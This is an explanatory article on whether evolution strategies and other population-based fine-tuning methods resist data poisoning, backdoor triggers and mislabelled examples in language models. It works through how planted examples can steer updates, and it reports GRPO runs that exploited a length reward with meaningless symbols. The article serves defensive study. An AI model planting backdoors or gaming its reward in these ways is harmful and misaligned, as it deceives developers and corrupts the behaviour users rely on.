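# Robustness of population-based fine-tuning to data poisoning and outlier examples

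## Population-based fine-tuning and corrupted training data

Population-based fine-tuning methods adapt a trained machine-learning model to a task by working with many versions of it. Some make randomly altered copies of one model and score each copy. Others train several models and combine their weights or their votes. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts a single model by following the slope of its error. The training data for any of these methods can contain bad examples, either by accident or because an attacker added them, and using many models may not limit the damage as much as one might expect.

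In fine-tuning, a developer takes a model that has already learned general patterns from a huge body of data and trains it further on a smaller set chosen for a particular task or domain. This is roughly the definition in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A common form for language models is instruction tuning, where each training example pairs an instruction with the output the model should give. Developers get these pairs by merging existing datasets, generating them with other models or writing them by hand, and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) warns that human-annotated and open-source data in particular leave room for tampering. The scale makes the data hard to check. Google's FLAN-PaLM drew on more than a thousand open-source datasets, according to *Poisoning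 Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), and OpenAI built InstructGPT partly from prompts that users had typed into its website.

### How one example moves a model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which in a language model usually number in the billions. For each training example the computer calculates a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the desired output a low probability. A first-order method then calculates the gradient of that loss by backpropagation. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, and it shows which small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. The method averages the gradients over a batch of examples, B, and steps the opposite way:

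w ← w − η · (1/|B|) · Σ ∇fᵢ(w)

Here w stands for the weights, fᵢ for the loss on example i, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size.

Every example has the same weight in that average, 1/|B|, but gradients vary widely in length, and longer ones move the average more. Wrong labels tend to produce long gradients. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the slope with respect to the model's score for the labelled answer has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. Suppose a model is 98% sure that a hostile restaurant review is negative. The slope has size 0.02 if the review is labelled "negative", but 0.98, or 49 times as large, if someone has labelled it "positive".

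Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, measured this imbalance in image classifiers. They gave a random 10% of the training images a wrong label and compared the gradients from the mislabelled and correct images. The mislabelled images contributed about as much as all the correct images together, or roughly ten times as much per image. The two groups' gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their similarity stayed below −0.75, where −1 means exactly opposite, for most of the period in which the network was memorising the wrong labels. Those networks were trained from scratch, so the factor of ten may well be different for a pretrained language model, but the reason for the imbalance is the same.

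Averaging over examples offers some protection and needs only one model. Random label errors push the gradient in different directions, and *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) points out that they roughly cancel in a larger batch, which brings the mean gradient closer to the one that correct labels would give. But this depends on the errors being random. A hundred examples that one person planted to teach the same false lesson all push the gradient the same way, and a larger batch drawn from the same data contains proportionally more of them.

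Zeroth-order methods skip the gradient. They use only losses or scores, which saves the memory that backpropagation needs, and that is much of their appeal for large models. Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization*, describe the common two-point version. The method draws a random direction u, shifts the weights a small distance λ along it, then the same distance the other way, and calculates the loss at both places. Its stand-in for the gradient is

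(1/|B|) · Σ [fᵢ(w + λu) − fᵢ(w − λu)] / 2λ · u

Each example contributes one number, the change in its loss between the two points, and the average of these numbers determines how far the weights move along u. When λ is very small and the result is averaged over many random directions, it equals the ordinary gradient. An example with a large gradient therefore tends to contribute a large number too.

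Gollapudi and colleagues give real cases from SNLI, a dataset in which the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One training example pairs a sentence about an excavator digging in cement with "a child was there", and is labeled as if the second followed from the first. That label is clearly wrong, and the example's contributions averaged about 672 in size. In another example, the model must judge whether a description of people in a city street with bright lights and glass buildings implies that there are people in front of brightly lit buildings. Reasonable people could disagree about the answer, and this example's contributions averaged about 622. Both averages are far above 50, the experiment's cap on any single contribution. Capping each example's contribution before averaging is called per-sample clipping, and a low enough cap gives every example nearly equal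 influence.

### Three kinds of population

The first kind consists of noisy copies of one model. Evolution strategies (ES), the best-known method of this kind, add random noise to the weights many times, score each altered copy, and move the weights towards the noise that scored well. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with billions of weights using a population of only 30, where earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. ES is a zeroth-order method, and the two-point estimate above can be read as a population of two. The copies differ only in their noise and are usually all scored on the same training data.

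Populations can also consist of models trained on different data. Vassilev and colleagues describe defences that split the training set into separate parts, train a model on each part and combine the models' predictions, so that each training example reaches only one member. A looser version averages the weights of separately fine-tuned models, and its robustness depends a good deal on whether their datasets overlapped.

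In federated learning, clients such as hospitals or phones train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client computes an update from its own records and sends it to a server, which combines the updates. The members of the population therefore have different owners as well as different data, and one of the owners may be hostile.

### Accidents and attacks

The mildest problem in an instruction-tuning dataset is an outlier example, one that is mislabelled, ambiguous or unlike the rest, with no attacker behind it. For example, an instruction asks whether the review "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us" is positive or negative, and the output is "positive" because an annotator clicked the wrong button. Careless preprocessing and automatic web scraping also produce such errors.

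*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) gives evidence of how much accidents like these matter. It reports ordinary first-order fine-tuning of three language models on data with several types of errors added on purpose. The table gives the models' accuracy in classifying reviews as positive or negative.

| Model | Clean data | 20% of labels flipped | 40% of labels flipped | Typos in 40% of inputs |
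|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 75.5% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion weights) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 57.7% | 94.2% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion weights) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 85.1% | 94.1% |

Typing and grammatical errors in the input had almost no effect. Wrong labels did real harm, though mostly when there were many of them. The smaller differences deserve some caution, because Llama-2 scored 95.1% with 30% of labels flipped, better than on clean data, which is hard to explain except as variation between runs. Still, a model that loses less than four points when a fifth of its labels are wrong is fairly tolerant of random error.

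In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately inserts or alters training examples to change what the model learns. Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model worse overall. In the imagined dataset, a rival company might add thousands of reviews with the wrong labels. An untargeted attack that only flips labels tends to need a large share of the data. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers can usually detect untargeted attacks by monitoring standard measures such as accuracy.

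Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because the attacker tries to produce a chosen behaviour on chosen inputs without changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. For example, they might add a few dozen training pairs stating that a particular brand of child car seat passed its crash tests, when it failed them. The model would still classify reviews as well as before, and would give wrong answers only when parents ask about that seat.

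A backdoor ties the behaviour to a trigger, such as a phrase that the attacker picks. Wan and colleagues used "James Bond" as an example trigger. They planted reviews that mention him and carry the label "positive", aiming to make the model treat any text containing his name as favourable. The effect can spread to tasks that the attacker did not poison. In their illustration, the poisoned model labels a violent remark about fans of the Bond films as containing no threat. Backdoors are hard to distinguish from targeted poisoning when the trigger is something that ordinary users type anyway, and Vassilev and colleagues classify some trigger-phrase attacks on language models as targeted.

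In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has a correct label, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. Wan and colleagues showed that such attacks can also work. This matters for any defence that looks for examples with unusually large losses or gradients, because the properties that make an example harmful only partly overlap with those that make it look unusual.

Measuring the effect of poisoning takes two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If testers put the trigger into 200 negative reviews and the model calls 190 of them positive, the attack success rate is 95%. An unpoisoned model will also get some of those reviews wrong, so its error rate should be reported alongside. The two numbers can change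 largely independently. In the James Bond experiments, clean accuracy stayed the same while attack success rate came close to 100%. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, attribute this to the capacity of deep networks, which can memorise poisoned examples without getting noticeably worse on the rest. High clean accuracy after training on corrupted data therefore does not show that a method resists backdoors.

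### What the attacker controls

Results on poisoning mean little without a statement of what the attacker can do, and the assumptions vary a lot. The most common is that the attacker controls some of the training examples, writing either both the input and the label or only the input, which someone else then labels. Wan and colleagues assume that the attacker controls 50 to 500 examples in a much larger pool and has no access to the model's weights.

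Another kind of attacker controls preference labels, which are human judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers often collect these from large numbers of people and fine-tune models on them. The attacker may only choose between answers, without writing any text. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which poisoned human feedback trained a model to produce forbidden behaviour whenever a prompt included a particular word, even though a few dishonest judges seem to give an attacker less influence than a few hundred invented documents.

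The strongest of these attackers controls an entire client in federated learning. This attacker does not have to train on any data and can send the server any update, including one scaled up to outweigh those from honest clients. Limiting the influence of each training example does not help against this attacker unless the server also limits the influence of each client.

### The crowd argument

Intuitively, a population should resist an odd or planted example, because even if the example skews one model, the others will outweigh it. Qiu and colleagues make a related argument for ES. They observed that reinforcement learning, the standard way to fine-tune a model on scores, tended to produce models that exploited loopholes in the scoring rule, while ES did not. They attribute this to ES optimising a distribution of solutions, which is harder to game than a single one. Their argument concerns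 flawed scoring rules, and it extends safely to corrupted training data only if members of the population can respond differently to the bad example.

Whether a population of models can limit the effect of a bad example depends on what is being averaged. If 63 examples in a batch of 64 each contribute 1 and a mislabelled one contributes 10, the mislabelled example supplies 10 parts in 73, or about 14% of the total. Averaging the scores of 30 noisy copies of the model on the same batch leaves that share at about 14% on the simplest estimate, because the bad example enters all 30 scores. Capping every contribution at 1 reduces the share to 1 in 64, under 2%, and doesn't require a population. Another option is to divide the training data among 30 separately trained models and let them vote, so that the bad example can change at most one vote, however large its contribution. But if each model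 belongs to a different participant, an attacker who owns one can corrupt its vote directly, without a bad example.

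## How evolution strategies weigh a single training example

Qiu and colleagues fine-tune a language model by repeating one short loop several hundred times. Each pass through the loop goes as follows.

1. Draw N sets of random noise, ε₁ to ε_N. Each set has one number for every weight in the model, and the numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. N is usually 30.
2. Make N altered copies of the model, w + σεₙ. The noise scale σ is about 0.001, so each weight moves only slightly.
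3. Let each copy answer the s training examples in the batch, and average its rewards: Rₙ = (1/s) · Σ rᵢ(w + σεₙ), where rᵢ is the reward on example i.
4. Turn the N averages into z-scores: Zₙ = (Rₙ − mean) / standard deviation, with both taken over the N copies.
5. Add up the noise, weighted by the z-scores: w ← w + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ, where α is the learning rate.

The computer can score all 30 models while storing only one. For each, it adds the noise to the stored model, scores the result and subtracts the noise. It later regenerates the same noise from a saved random seed.

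Suppose three copies try 200 arithmetic problems and get 120, 124 and 128 right. Their average rewards are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64, and their z-scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The step moves the weights towards the third copy's noise and away from the first copy's by the same amount. The second copy has no effect. The last two steps of the loop depend only on how many problems each copy solved, not on which ones. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to correct this loss of information in *DART-ES*.

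### What the experiments measured

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. From 49, 41 and 73, for example, it can make 17 as 49 − (73 − 41). Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights were trained on 200 of these puzzles and tested on 2,000 new ones. With the same total number of scored answers, ES improved every model more than the reinforcement-learning methods did. It also used the same settings throughout, while the settings for each reinforcement-learning run were tuned. On two harder puzzles, ES raised a 14-billion-weight model from 0.2% to 29.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, and a 3-billion-weight model from 2.5% to 69.5% on small Sudokus.

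A second experiment bears more directly on robustness. Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to give shorter answers, using a reward that depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of a reference answer. The reference answer to "3+5=" is "8", so any single character gets the maximum reward, even if it is wrong.

The comparison method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes the above-average ones more likely. GRPO can include a penalty for drifting from the original model. The table gives the mean reward and the KL divergence, with standard deviations over repeated runs. KL divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the original model.

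| Method | Mean reward | KL divergence | Exploited the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
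| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

With little or no penalty, some GRPO runs produced a model that answered in short strings of meaningless symbols. The averages exclude those runs. ES never did this, even though it had no penalty, and it earned similar rewards while usually staying closer to the original model. The experiment was small, with two training prompts, eight test prompts and four runs per setting.

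Qiu and colleagues offer two reasons why ES may be less prone than GRPO to exploiting the reward rule. First, GRPO makes a random choice at every word fragment, so it has many chances to produce a symbol that exploits the rule, whereas ES adds noise once per copy of the model. Second, ES optimises a distribution of solutions, which means it looks for a high average reward across nearby models. Suppose a loophole scores 1.0 at one exact setting of the weights but 0.2 at most settings around it, while an honest solution scores 0.8 everywhere nearby. The honest solution has the higher average. This smoothing explanation is plausible, but Qiu and colleagues say it still lacks direct evidence.

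None of these experiments corrupts the data. In the conciseness test, the scoring rule was at fault and both training examples were fine. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model trained with ES is less likely to overfit to particular examples, which would matter a lot for poisoning, but they don't test this with wrong or planted answers. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also objects that most of the study relied on a single dataset and lacked a thorough analysis of how models degrade as training continues.

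### One part in s

In the absence of a direct test, the mathematics of the update gives a fairly clear answer. ES climbs the smoothed objective, J(w) = E[R(w + σε)], where E means the average over all possible noise. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, give its gradient as

∇J(w) = (1/σ) · E[R(w + σε) · ε]

The formula multiplies each copy's reward by its noise and averages the products, which gives the direction that increases reward. Suppose that raising one weight makes the model more accurate. Copies whose noise raises that weight will tend to score higher than copies whose noise lowers it, so the positive products outweigh the negative ones and the average for that weight is above zero.

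The reward R is itself an average over s examples, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

E[R(w + σε) · ε] = (1/s) · Σ E[rᵢ(w + σε) · ε]

The pull of example i is E[rᵢ(w + σε) · ε], which equals σ times the gradient of that example's smoothed reward. Each example's pull has a weight of 1/s in the update, the same weight its gradient has in ordinary fine-tuning. Smoothing can change the size and direction of a pull, but it doesn't compare examples with one another, so it can't discount an example for being an outlier.

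This equation does not contain the population size N. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, prove that for continuous rewards, before any normalisation, the expected update is the same for every N, while the update's variance falls in proportion to 1/N. A larger population therefore gives a better estimate of the same expected update, including the contribution of poisoned examples.

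With z-scored rewards, the random part of a step along any one direction in weight space has a standard deviation of about 1/√N, where N is the number of copies. That is 0.18 for 30 copies and 0.018 for 3,000. If a group of planted examples pulls with a strength of 0.1 along some direction, the noise will mostly hide that pull in a single step with 30 copies, but the pull will be clear with 3,000. A larger population would therefore, if anything, help an attacker.

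A small population doesn't offer much protection either, because training takes many steps. The Countdown runs used 500 steps of 30 copies each, or 15,000 copies in all. Over that many copies, random errors mostly cancel, while a pull in a consistent direction adds up. Cho and Han formalize this for a fixed total number of copies. If the learning rate rises in proportion to N, the number of copies per step, then many steps with few copies produce the same total drift and scatter as few steps with many copies, at least while the weights stay close to where they started.

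As long as the update uses the raw scores, a bad example has the same average influence whether the copies of the model score different examples or the same ones. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 examples contains one bad one, and 30 copies each score their own random 100. The bad example reaches about three copies and makes up 1/100 of each one's score, so it accounts for 1/1,000 of the update on average. If all 30 copies share one batch of 100 instead, the bad example appears in one step out of ten and makes up 1/100 of every score in that step, which also averages 1/1,000. Accuracy is therefore the only reason here to prefer one arrangement over the other. Lenc, Elsen and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods*, tried both on image classifiers. Accuracy was better with separate batches on handwritten digits and with shared batches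 on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs.

### A cap that comes from the reward

The reward in ES can limit the influence of an odd example. Many ES experiments on language models, including the mathematics experiments of Qiu and colleagues, give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If an example's reward always lies between 0 and 1, the length of its pull cannot exceed 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

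The proof is short. Pick any direction through the weights and call the noise along it a, which is a single number from the standard bell curve. The example pulls hardest along this direction if its reward is 1 whenever a is positive and 0 whenever a is negative. The pull is then

∫₀^∞ a · (1/√(2π)) · e^(−a²/2) da = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40

No other reward between 0 and 1 can do better, whichever direction is chosen. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses the same integral for image classifiers. There the noise is on the image rather than the weights, but the mathematics is identical.

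The cap is tighter when most copies get the same reward. A result in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), again about noisy inputs, implies that the cap depends on the average reward. It is 0.40 if half of all possible copies earn the reward on that example, 0.18 if a tenth do and 0.027 if one in a hundred does. The cap is also low when nearly every copy gets the example right, since the model has little left to learn from it.

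A reward based on cross-entropy has no such cap. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the listed answer, and it can fall without limit as that probability approaches zero. With little noise, ES then has the same imbalance as ordinary fine-tuning, and the hostile restaurant review labelled "positive" affects the update much more than it would with the right label. With a right-or-wrong reward, and noise too weak to change the model's answer, every copy outputs "negative" and earns 0, so the mislabelled review has no effect on the update.

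Sun and colleagues note that a problem too hard for any copy to solve adds zero to every score, so it can't favour any direction. The same is true of a problem with a wrong answer key if no copy gives that wrong answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for reinforcement learning with checkable answers. It calls a wrong label inactive if the model never produces that answer, which wastes the training example, and active if the model sometimes does, in which case training reinforces the wrong answer.

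This probably removes a good share of accidental errors. If a typing slip turns the answer 12 into 7,341, no copy is likely to match it. Common mistakes are harder to remove because copies will sometimes make them too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested this case, though with reinforcement learning and not ES, by replacing correct answers with the wrong answer that the model itself gave most often. Performance stayed close to normal in most settings with up to 30% of the answers replaced. At higher rates, Qwen models tolerated 70% on mathematics and science problems, but Qwen on graph problems and Llama models got worse at 50%. So a right-or-wrong reward seems to tolerate a lot of scattered error even without a population of perturbed models. However, an attacker can choose an answer that some copies will give. It is also unclear whether 30 copies would ever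 come across a rare planted behaviour.

Accuracy is a bounded reward, but on a small batch it moves in coarse steps. Lenc and colleagues used log-likelihood, the cross-entropy kind of reward, for this reason and because accuracy trained their image classifiers less well. Cho and Han measured how often those steps produce ties between paired copies of a model, where the same noise is added to one copy and subtracted from the other. With a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model and batches of 16 school mathematics problems, the two copies got the same number right in 19% of cases, and those pairs gave ES nothing to learn from. Cross-entropy almost never produces ties, but switching to it removes the limit on how much a single example can affect the reward.

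Some rewards in the ES literature have a wide range. The cap grows with the range, so a reward between 0 and 10 allows a pull of up to 4.0. The conciseness reward counted characters, and Qiu and colleagues rescaled it when reporting results so that 0 stood for a miss of 2,000 characters. In raw characters, a prompt whose answers vary by hundreds of characters from copy to copy would easily outweigh one whose answers vary by two or three, so an odd example could have a great deal of influence.

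A method can also weight examples unequally on purpose. Sun and colleagues keep a running record of the share of copies that solve each problem, p, and multiply the problem's reward by c + e^(−κp), where c and κ are positive constants, so problems that few copies solve count for more. With c = 1 and κ = 3, for example, a problem that 5% of copies solve would get a weight of 1.86, and one that every copy solves would get 1.05. The method also brings rarely solved problems back for extra practice, and drops them from the practice list after several rounds without a success. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, this raised average accuracy across five models from 72.07% to 73.53%. But the method would also give more weight to a mislabelled problem whose wrong answer a few copies happen to give, because its recorded solve rate would be low, like that of a hard problem.

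### When the clean signal fades

The cap limits an example's absolute influence. Its relative influence in a given step also depends on the influence of the other examples, which changes during training.

Here is an invented case, with round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A batch has 200 examples with right-or-wrong rewards, and an attacker planted two of them. Half of the copies give the planted answer to both and the other half to neither. The first half therefore gets an extra 2/200, or 0.01, in average reward, which gives the scores a standard deviation of 0.005 from the poison alone. Assume that a copy's performance on the planted examples is unrelated to its performance on the clean ones. The variances then simply add, and the poison's share of the total is

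0.005² / (0.005² + clean standard deviation²)

Early in training, the copies differ a lot on the clean examples, and a standard deviation of 0.03 is reasonable. The copies increasingly agree as the model masters the clean task. If they disagree on only one clean example, which a fifth of them get wrong, the standard deviation is 0.002.

| Stage | Standard deviation from clean examples | Poison's share of the variance | Poison's 0.01 advantage in z-score units |
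|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.03 | 3% | 0.33 |
| Later | 0.005 | 50% | 1.41 |
| Clean task nearly solved | 0.002 | 86% | 1.86 |

The attacker does the same thing in every row. The share rises from 3% to 86% only because the copies come to score about the same on the clean examples.

The last column comes from the z-scores, which are divided by the standard deviation and so always have the same spread, however small the real differences between the copies have become. The 0.01 advantage is a third of a standard deviation at the start and almost two at the end, so the planted examples push the weights between five and six times as hard. Without the division, the advantage would stay at 0.01 throughout. Cho and Han call unnormalised ES "self-annealing" because its steps shrink as the differences between copies shrink, and they point out that z-scoring removes this property. In the invented case,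 z-scoring also undoes much of the cap. The two planted examples can together pull with a strength of at most 0.004 before normalisation, but up to 0.74 after it in the last row.

The effect is most extreme in very small populations. With two scores, the z-scores are always +1 and −1 (or a fixed fraction of that, depending on how one calculates the standard deviation), whether the scores differ by half the batch or by one answer. If two copies tie on every clean example and differ on one planted example, the planted example determines the whole step, at full size. Cho and Han found that this can be very damaging even with clean data. They trained three sizes of Qwen model on two tasks, using a right-or-wrong reward and two pairs of copies per step. With z-scoring, accuracy fell towards zero in all six combinations of model and task. Without it, none collapsed and five improved. With 30 copies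 the problem is milder because z-scoring preserves the relative sizes of the differences between scores, but it still removes their overall scale.

They also propose, but didn't test, setting a minimum for the standard deviation so that the division can't enlarge very small differences. In the invented case, a minimum of 0.02 would leave the early stage unchanged and reduce the poison's advantage in the final stage from 1.86 to 0.5. Stopping early would help for much the same reason. However, the minimum would also slow the learning of the last few clean examples, since it affects all small differences.

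This result depends partly on the assumption that the clean and planted examples are unrelated. If giving both planted answers made a copy get three clean ones wrong, that copy would score 0.005 lower overall, and ES would move away from the planted behaviour. The clean majority can outweigh the poisoned examples in this way, in ordinary fine-tuning as well as in ES. This offers little protection against targeted poisoning, which leaves the clean answers unchanged.

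Some evidence from reinforcement learning supports the timing, at least. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, accuracy on the mislabelled problems at first rose about as fast as accuracy on the clean ones, and only fell behind later. We would expect this if the clean examples dominate early, but the method wasn't ES and other explanations are possible.

Some methods related to ES would probably fare worse. One is optimisation via integration, which Ackermann and Peluchetti (2026) compare with ES in *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers*. It replaces the model with a weighted average of its noisy copies. Each copy's weight grows exponentially with its reward, which in practice is first divided by the standard deviation of rewards across the population. A copy that gives the planted answers would get 1.4 times the weight of an otherwise equal copy in the first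 row of the table, and 6.4 times in the last row.

### Ranks in place of scores

Many versions of ES replace the scores with ranks before calculating the update, a step known as fitness shaping. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) introduced it so that rescaling the reward would not change the update as long as the copies stayed in the same order. Salimans and colleagues write that it "removes the influence of outlier individuals in each population", where an individual is one noisy copy of the model rather than a training example.

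Lenc and colleagues used a common formula in which a copy's value falls with the logarithm of its rank, and the bottom half of the population all get the same low value. With four copies, the values from best to worst are 0.48, 0.02, −0.25 and −0.25. Copies that score 0.63, 0.62, 0.61 and 0.60 get these values, and they would get the same ones if the best copy had scored 0.90 by a fluke. Ranking therefore limits the influence of an extreme copy. Z-scores limit it much less, because a single very high score gets a value far above the rest and squeezes the others together.

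An extreme example, however, can change the order of the copies. Suppose four copies share a batch, the reward is a sum of log-probabilities, and one example has a wrong label. The numbers below are again invented.

| Copy | Clean examples | Mislabelled example | Total | Value from rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10.0 | −9.0 | −19.0 | −0.25 |
| B | −10.2 | −8.0 | −18.2 | −0.25 |
| C | −10.4 | −7.0 | −17.4 | 0.02 |
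| D | −10.6 | −6.0 | −16.6 | 0.48 |

On the clean examples, A is the best copy and D the worst. Scores on the mislabelled example vary so much more between copies that they reverse this order, and ES moves towards D. Ranking the copies doesn't correct this, because none of the four totals is an outlier. Late in training, ranking can make the problem worse. Once the copies tie on the clean examples, a planted example that changes the total by a fraction of a point decides which copy ranks first, and that copy gets a weight of 0.48 however small its lead.

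Ranking the scores helps more if each copy is scored on its own batch. The mislabelled example then reaches only some of the copies and drags their scores far down, but the ranking limits how much each of those low scores can move the weights. However, separate batches did worse on CIFAR-10, and Lenc and colleagues suspect that they add too much random variation to the scores on a harder task. With a shared batch, limiting the example's influence requires a bounded reward or per-sample clipping.

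## Robustness to changed weights is not robustness to bad data

A bounded reward or per-sample clipping limits how much one example can affect the update. Smoothing might also help, because ES optimizes the average reward over many nearby weights. If a model can fit an odd example only with very precise weights, most of the perturbed copies will lose that fit, and ES should find a broader solution that doesn't fit the example.

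A model with a single weight, w, is enough to show the effect. Suppose the reward has a narrow peak of height 1.0 at w = 0 and a broad hill of height 0.6 at w = 5. Both are shaped like bell curves, with standard deviations of 0.1 for the peak and 1 for the hill. Averaging over noise of scale σ lowers the top of a bell curve with height h and standard deviation b to

h · b / √(b² + σ²)

| Noise scale σ | Narrow peak | Broad hill |
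|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The peak is the better solution until σ reaches about 0.135, above which the hill is better. In models with many weights, a narrow peak loses its advantage at a lower σ, because the reduction applies once for every direction in which the peak is narrow. If the peak and the hill had these widths in ten directions, a σ of 0.05 would reduce the peak to 0.33 and the hill only to 0.59.

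### Tests with noisy weights

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, observed this behaviour in small landscapes with two weights. One had a row of minor peaks on the way to the highest point. With σ = 0.16, ES went past them, but with σ = 0.002 it got stuck on the first. Another landscape was a hill with a hole at the top, where the reward was zero. With σ = 0.16, ES put the centre of its cloud in the hole because the copies around it scored well. This is a drawback in practice because the developer keeps the model at the centre.

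Their main experiment used a neural network with about 167,000 weights that controls a simulated walking humanoid. They trained networks with ES, with a genetic algorithm (which mutates the best networks of each generation) and with TRPO, a gradient-based form of reinforcement learning. They took ten networks from each method, all with about the same walking score, and made 1,000 copies of each with noise added to the weights. The ES networks kept significantly more of their score than the others. The test somewhat favoured ES, which had trained with the same noise scale, 0.02. TRPO networks also kept more of their score than those from the genetic algorithm, even though TRPO adds no noise to the weights during training.

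Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, applied the same idea to safety training, which teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. They define a robustness gap,

Rob(w) = E[f(w + ρv)] − f(w)

where f is the loss on safety examples, v is bell-curve noise and ρ is its scale. The gap is the average rise in the loss when noise disturbs the weights. For small ρ, it is roughly ρ²/2 times the sum of the loss's curvatures over all the weights, so a flat region has a small gap.

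Liu and colleagues prove that a zeroth-order step can shrink this gap after first-order training has finished. At that point the gradient of f is zero, so a small step barely changes f. The smoothed loss may still have a slope there, and a small enough step down that slope reduces the expected gap.

In the experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct received 100 first-order steps of safety training on 800 examples, followed by 10 zeroth-order steps. The zeroth-order steps changed either the whole model or only the four layers where disturbances did the most damage. The table shows how often the model gave a harmful answer to a harmful request, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, and activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while answering.

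| Disturbance after training | First-order only | Plus 10 zeroth-order steps, all layers | Plus 10 zeroth-order steps, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Weights quantised to 4 bits | 8.3% | 5.7% | 7.3% |
| Weights and activations quantised to 4 bits | 25.0% | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| Noise in weights | 10.7% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| Noise in activations | 26.0% | 25.1% | 23.7% |

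Ten zeroth-order steps also did better than ten more first-order steps, so the gains don't come merely from longer training. But most of the gains are small. The rates without added noise are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which implies about 300 test requests, so one point is about three answers. The method also helped most against quantisation, which is odd because weight noise is the closest match to the noise in the zeroth-order steps. At the level of weight noise in the table, the all-layer version made no difference on any of the three safety measures. The four-layer version improved two of them and made the third slightly worse.

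### Broad solutions can be bad ones

Neither experiment changes the training data. Lehman and colleagues suggest that networks that tolerate noise in their weights might also tolerate other kinds of noise, but leave the question open. A small robustness gap doesn't show that a model behaves well, because a model that answers every harmful request, with or without noise, also has a gap close to zero.

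Smoothing protects against bad data only if the bad behaviour needs more precise weights than the good behaviour. This is plausible for a single error. To call one hostile restaurant review positive and all similar reviews negative, the model has to make an exception, which small changes to the weights could easily undo. It is less plausible for planted examples that agree with one another. If a few dozen differently worded questions about a car seat all have the same false answer, the model can learn a general rule, which probably survives small changes about as well as any true fact in the data.

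The one-weight example can include this case. Suppose two hills have the same standard deviation of 1, and the model earns 0.60 from clean examples at the peak of each. On one hill it also gives the planted answers, which make up 2% of the batch, so it earns 0.62 there. With σ = 0.5, the average rewards at the two peaks are 0.537 and 0.555. Smoothing lowers both by the same factor, so the poisoned hill stays higher at every noise scale.

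Some evidence suggests that bad behaviour can be the broader solution. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* studies models that become harmful in many unrelated settings after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. A model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but the general solution was "measurably more stable and more efficient". If that stability extends to random weight noise, ES would tend to produce the more harmful model.

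The closest thing to a test with bad data comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a first-order method that looks for flat regions by taking the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) reports results for image classifiers trained on data with 60% of the labels replaced at random. SAM did noticeably better than ordinary training on the test images, but it still needed early stopping because it began to fit the wrong labels later in training. In *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?* (2023), Chen, Zhang and colleagues studied a simplified two-layer network and traced the benefit to SAM learning less noise early on. They consider explanations based on curvature insufficient. So a method that seeks flat regions can help with random errors, but perhaps not because the final solution is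 flat. Random labels also differ from planted examples, which teach the model something consistent.

### How far ES moves a model

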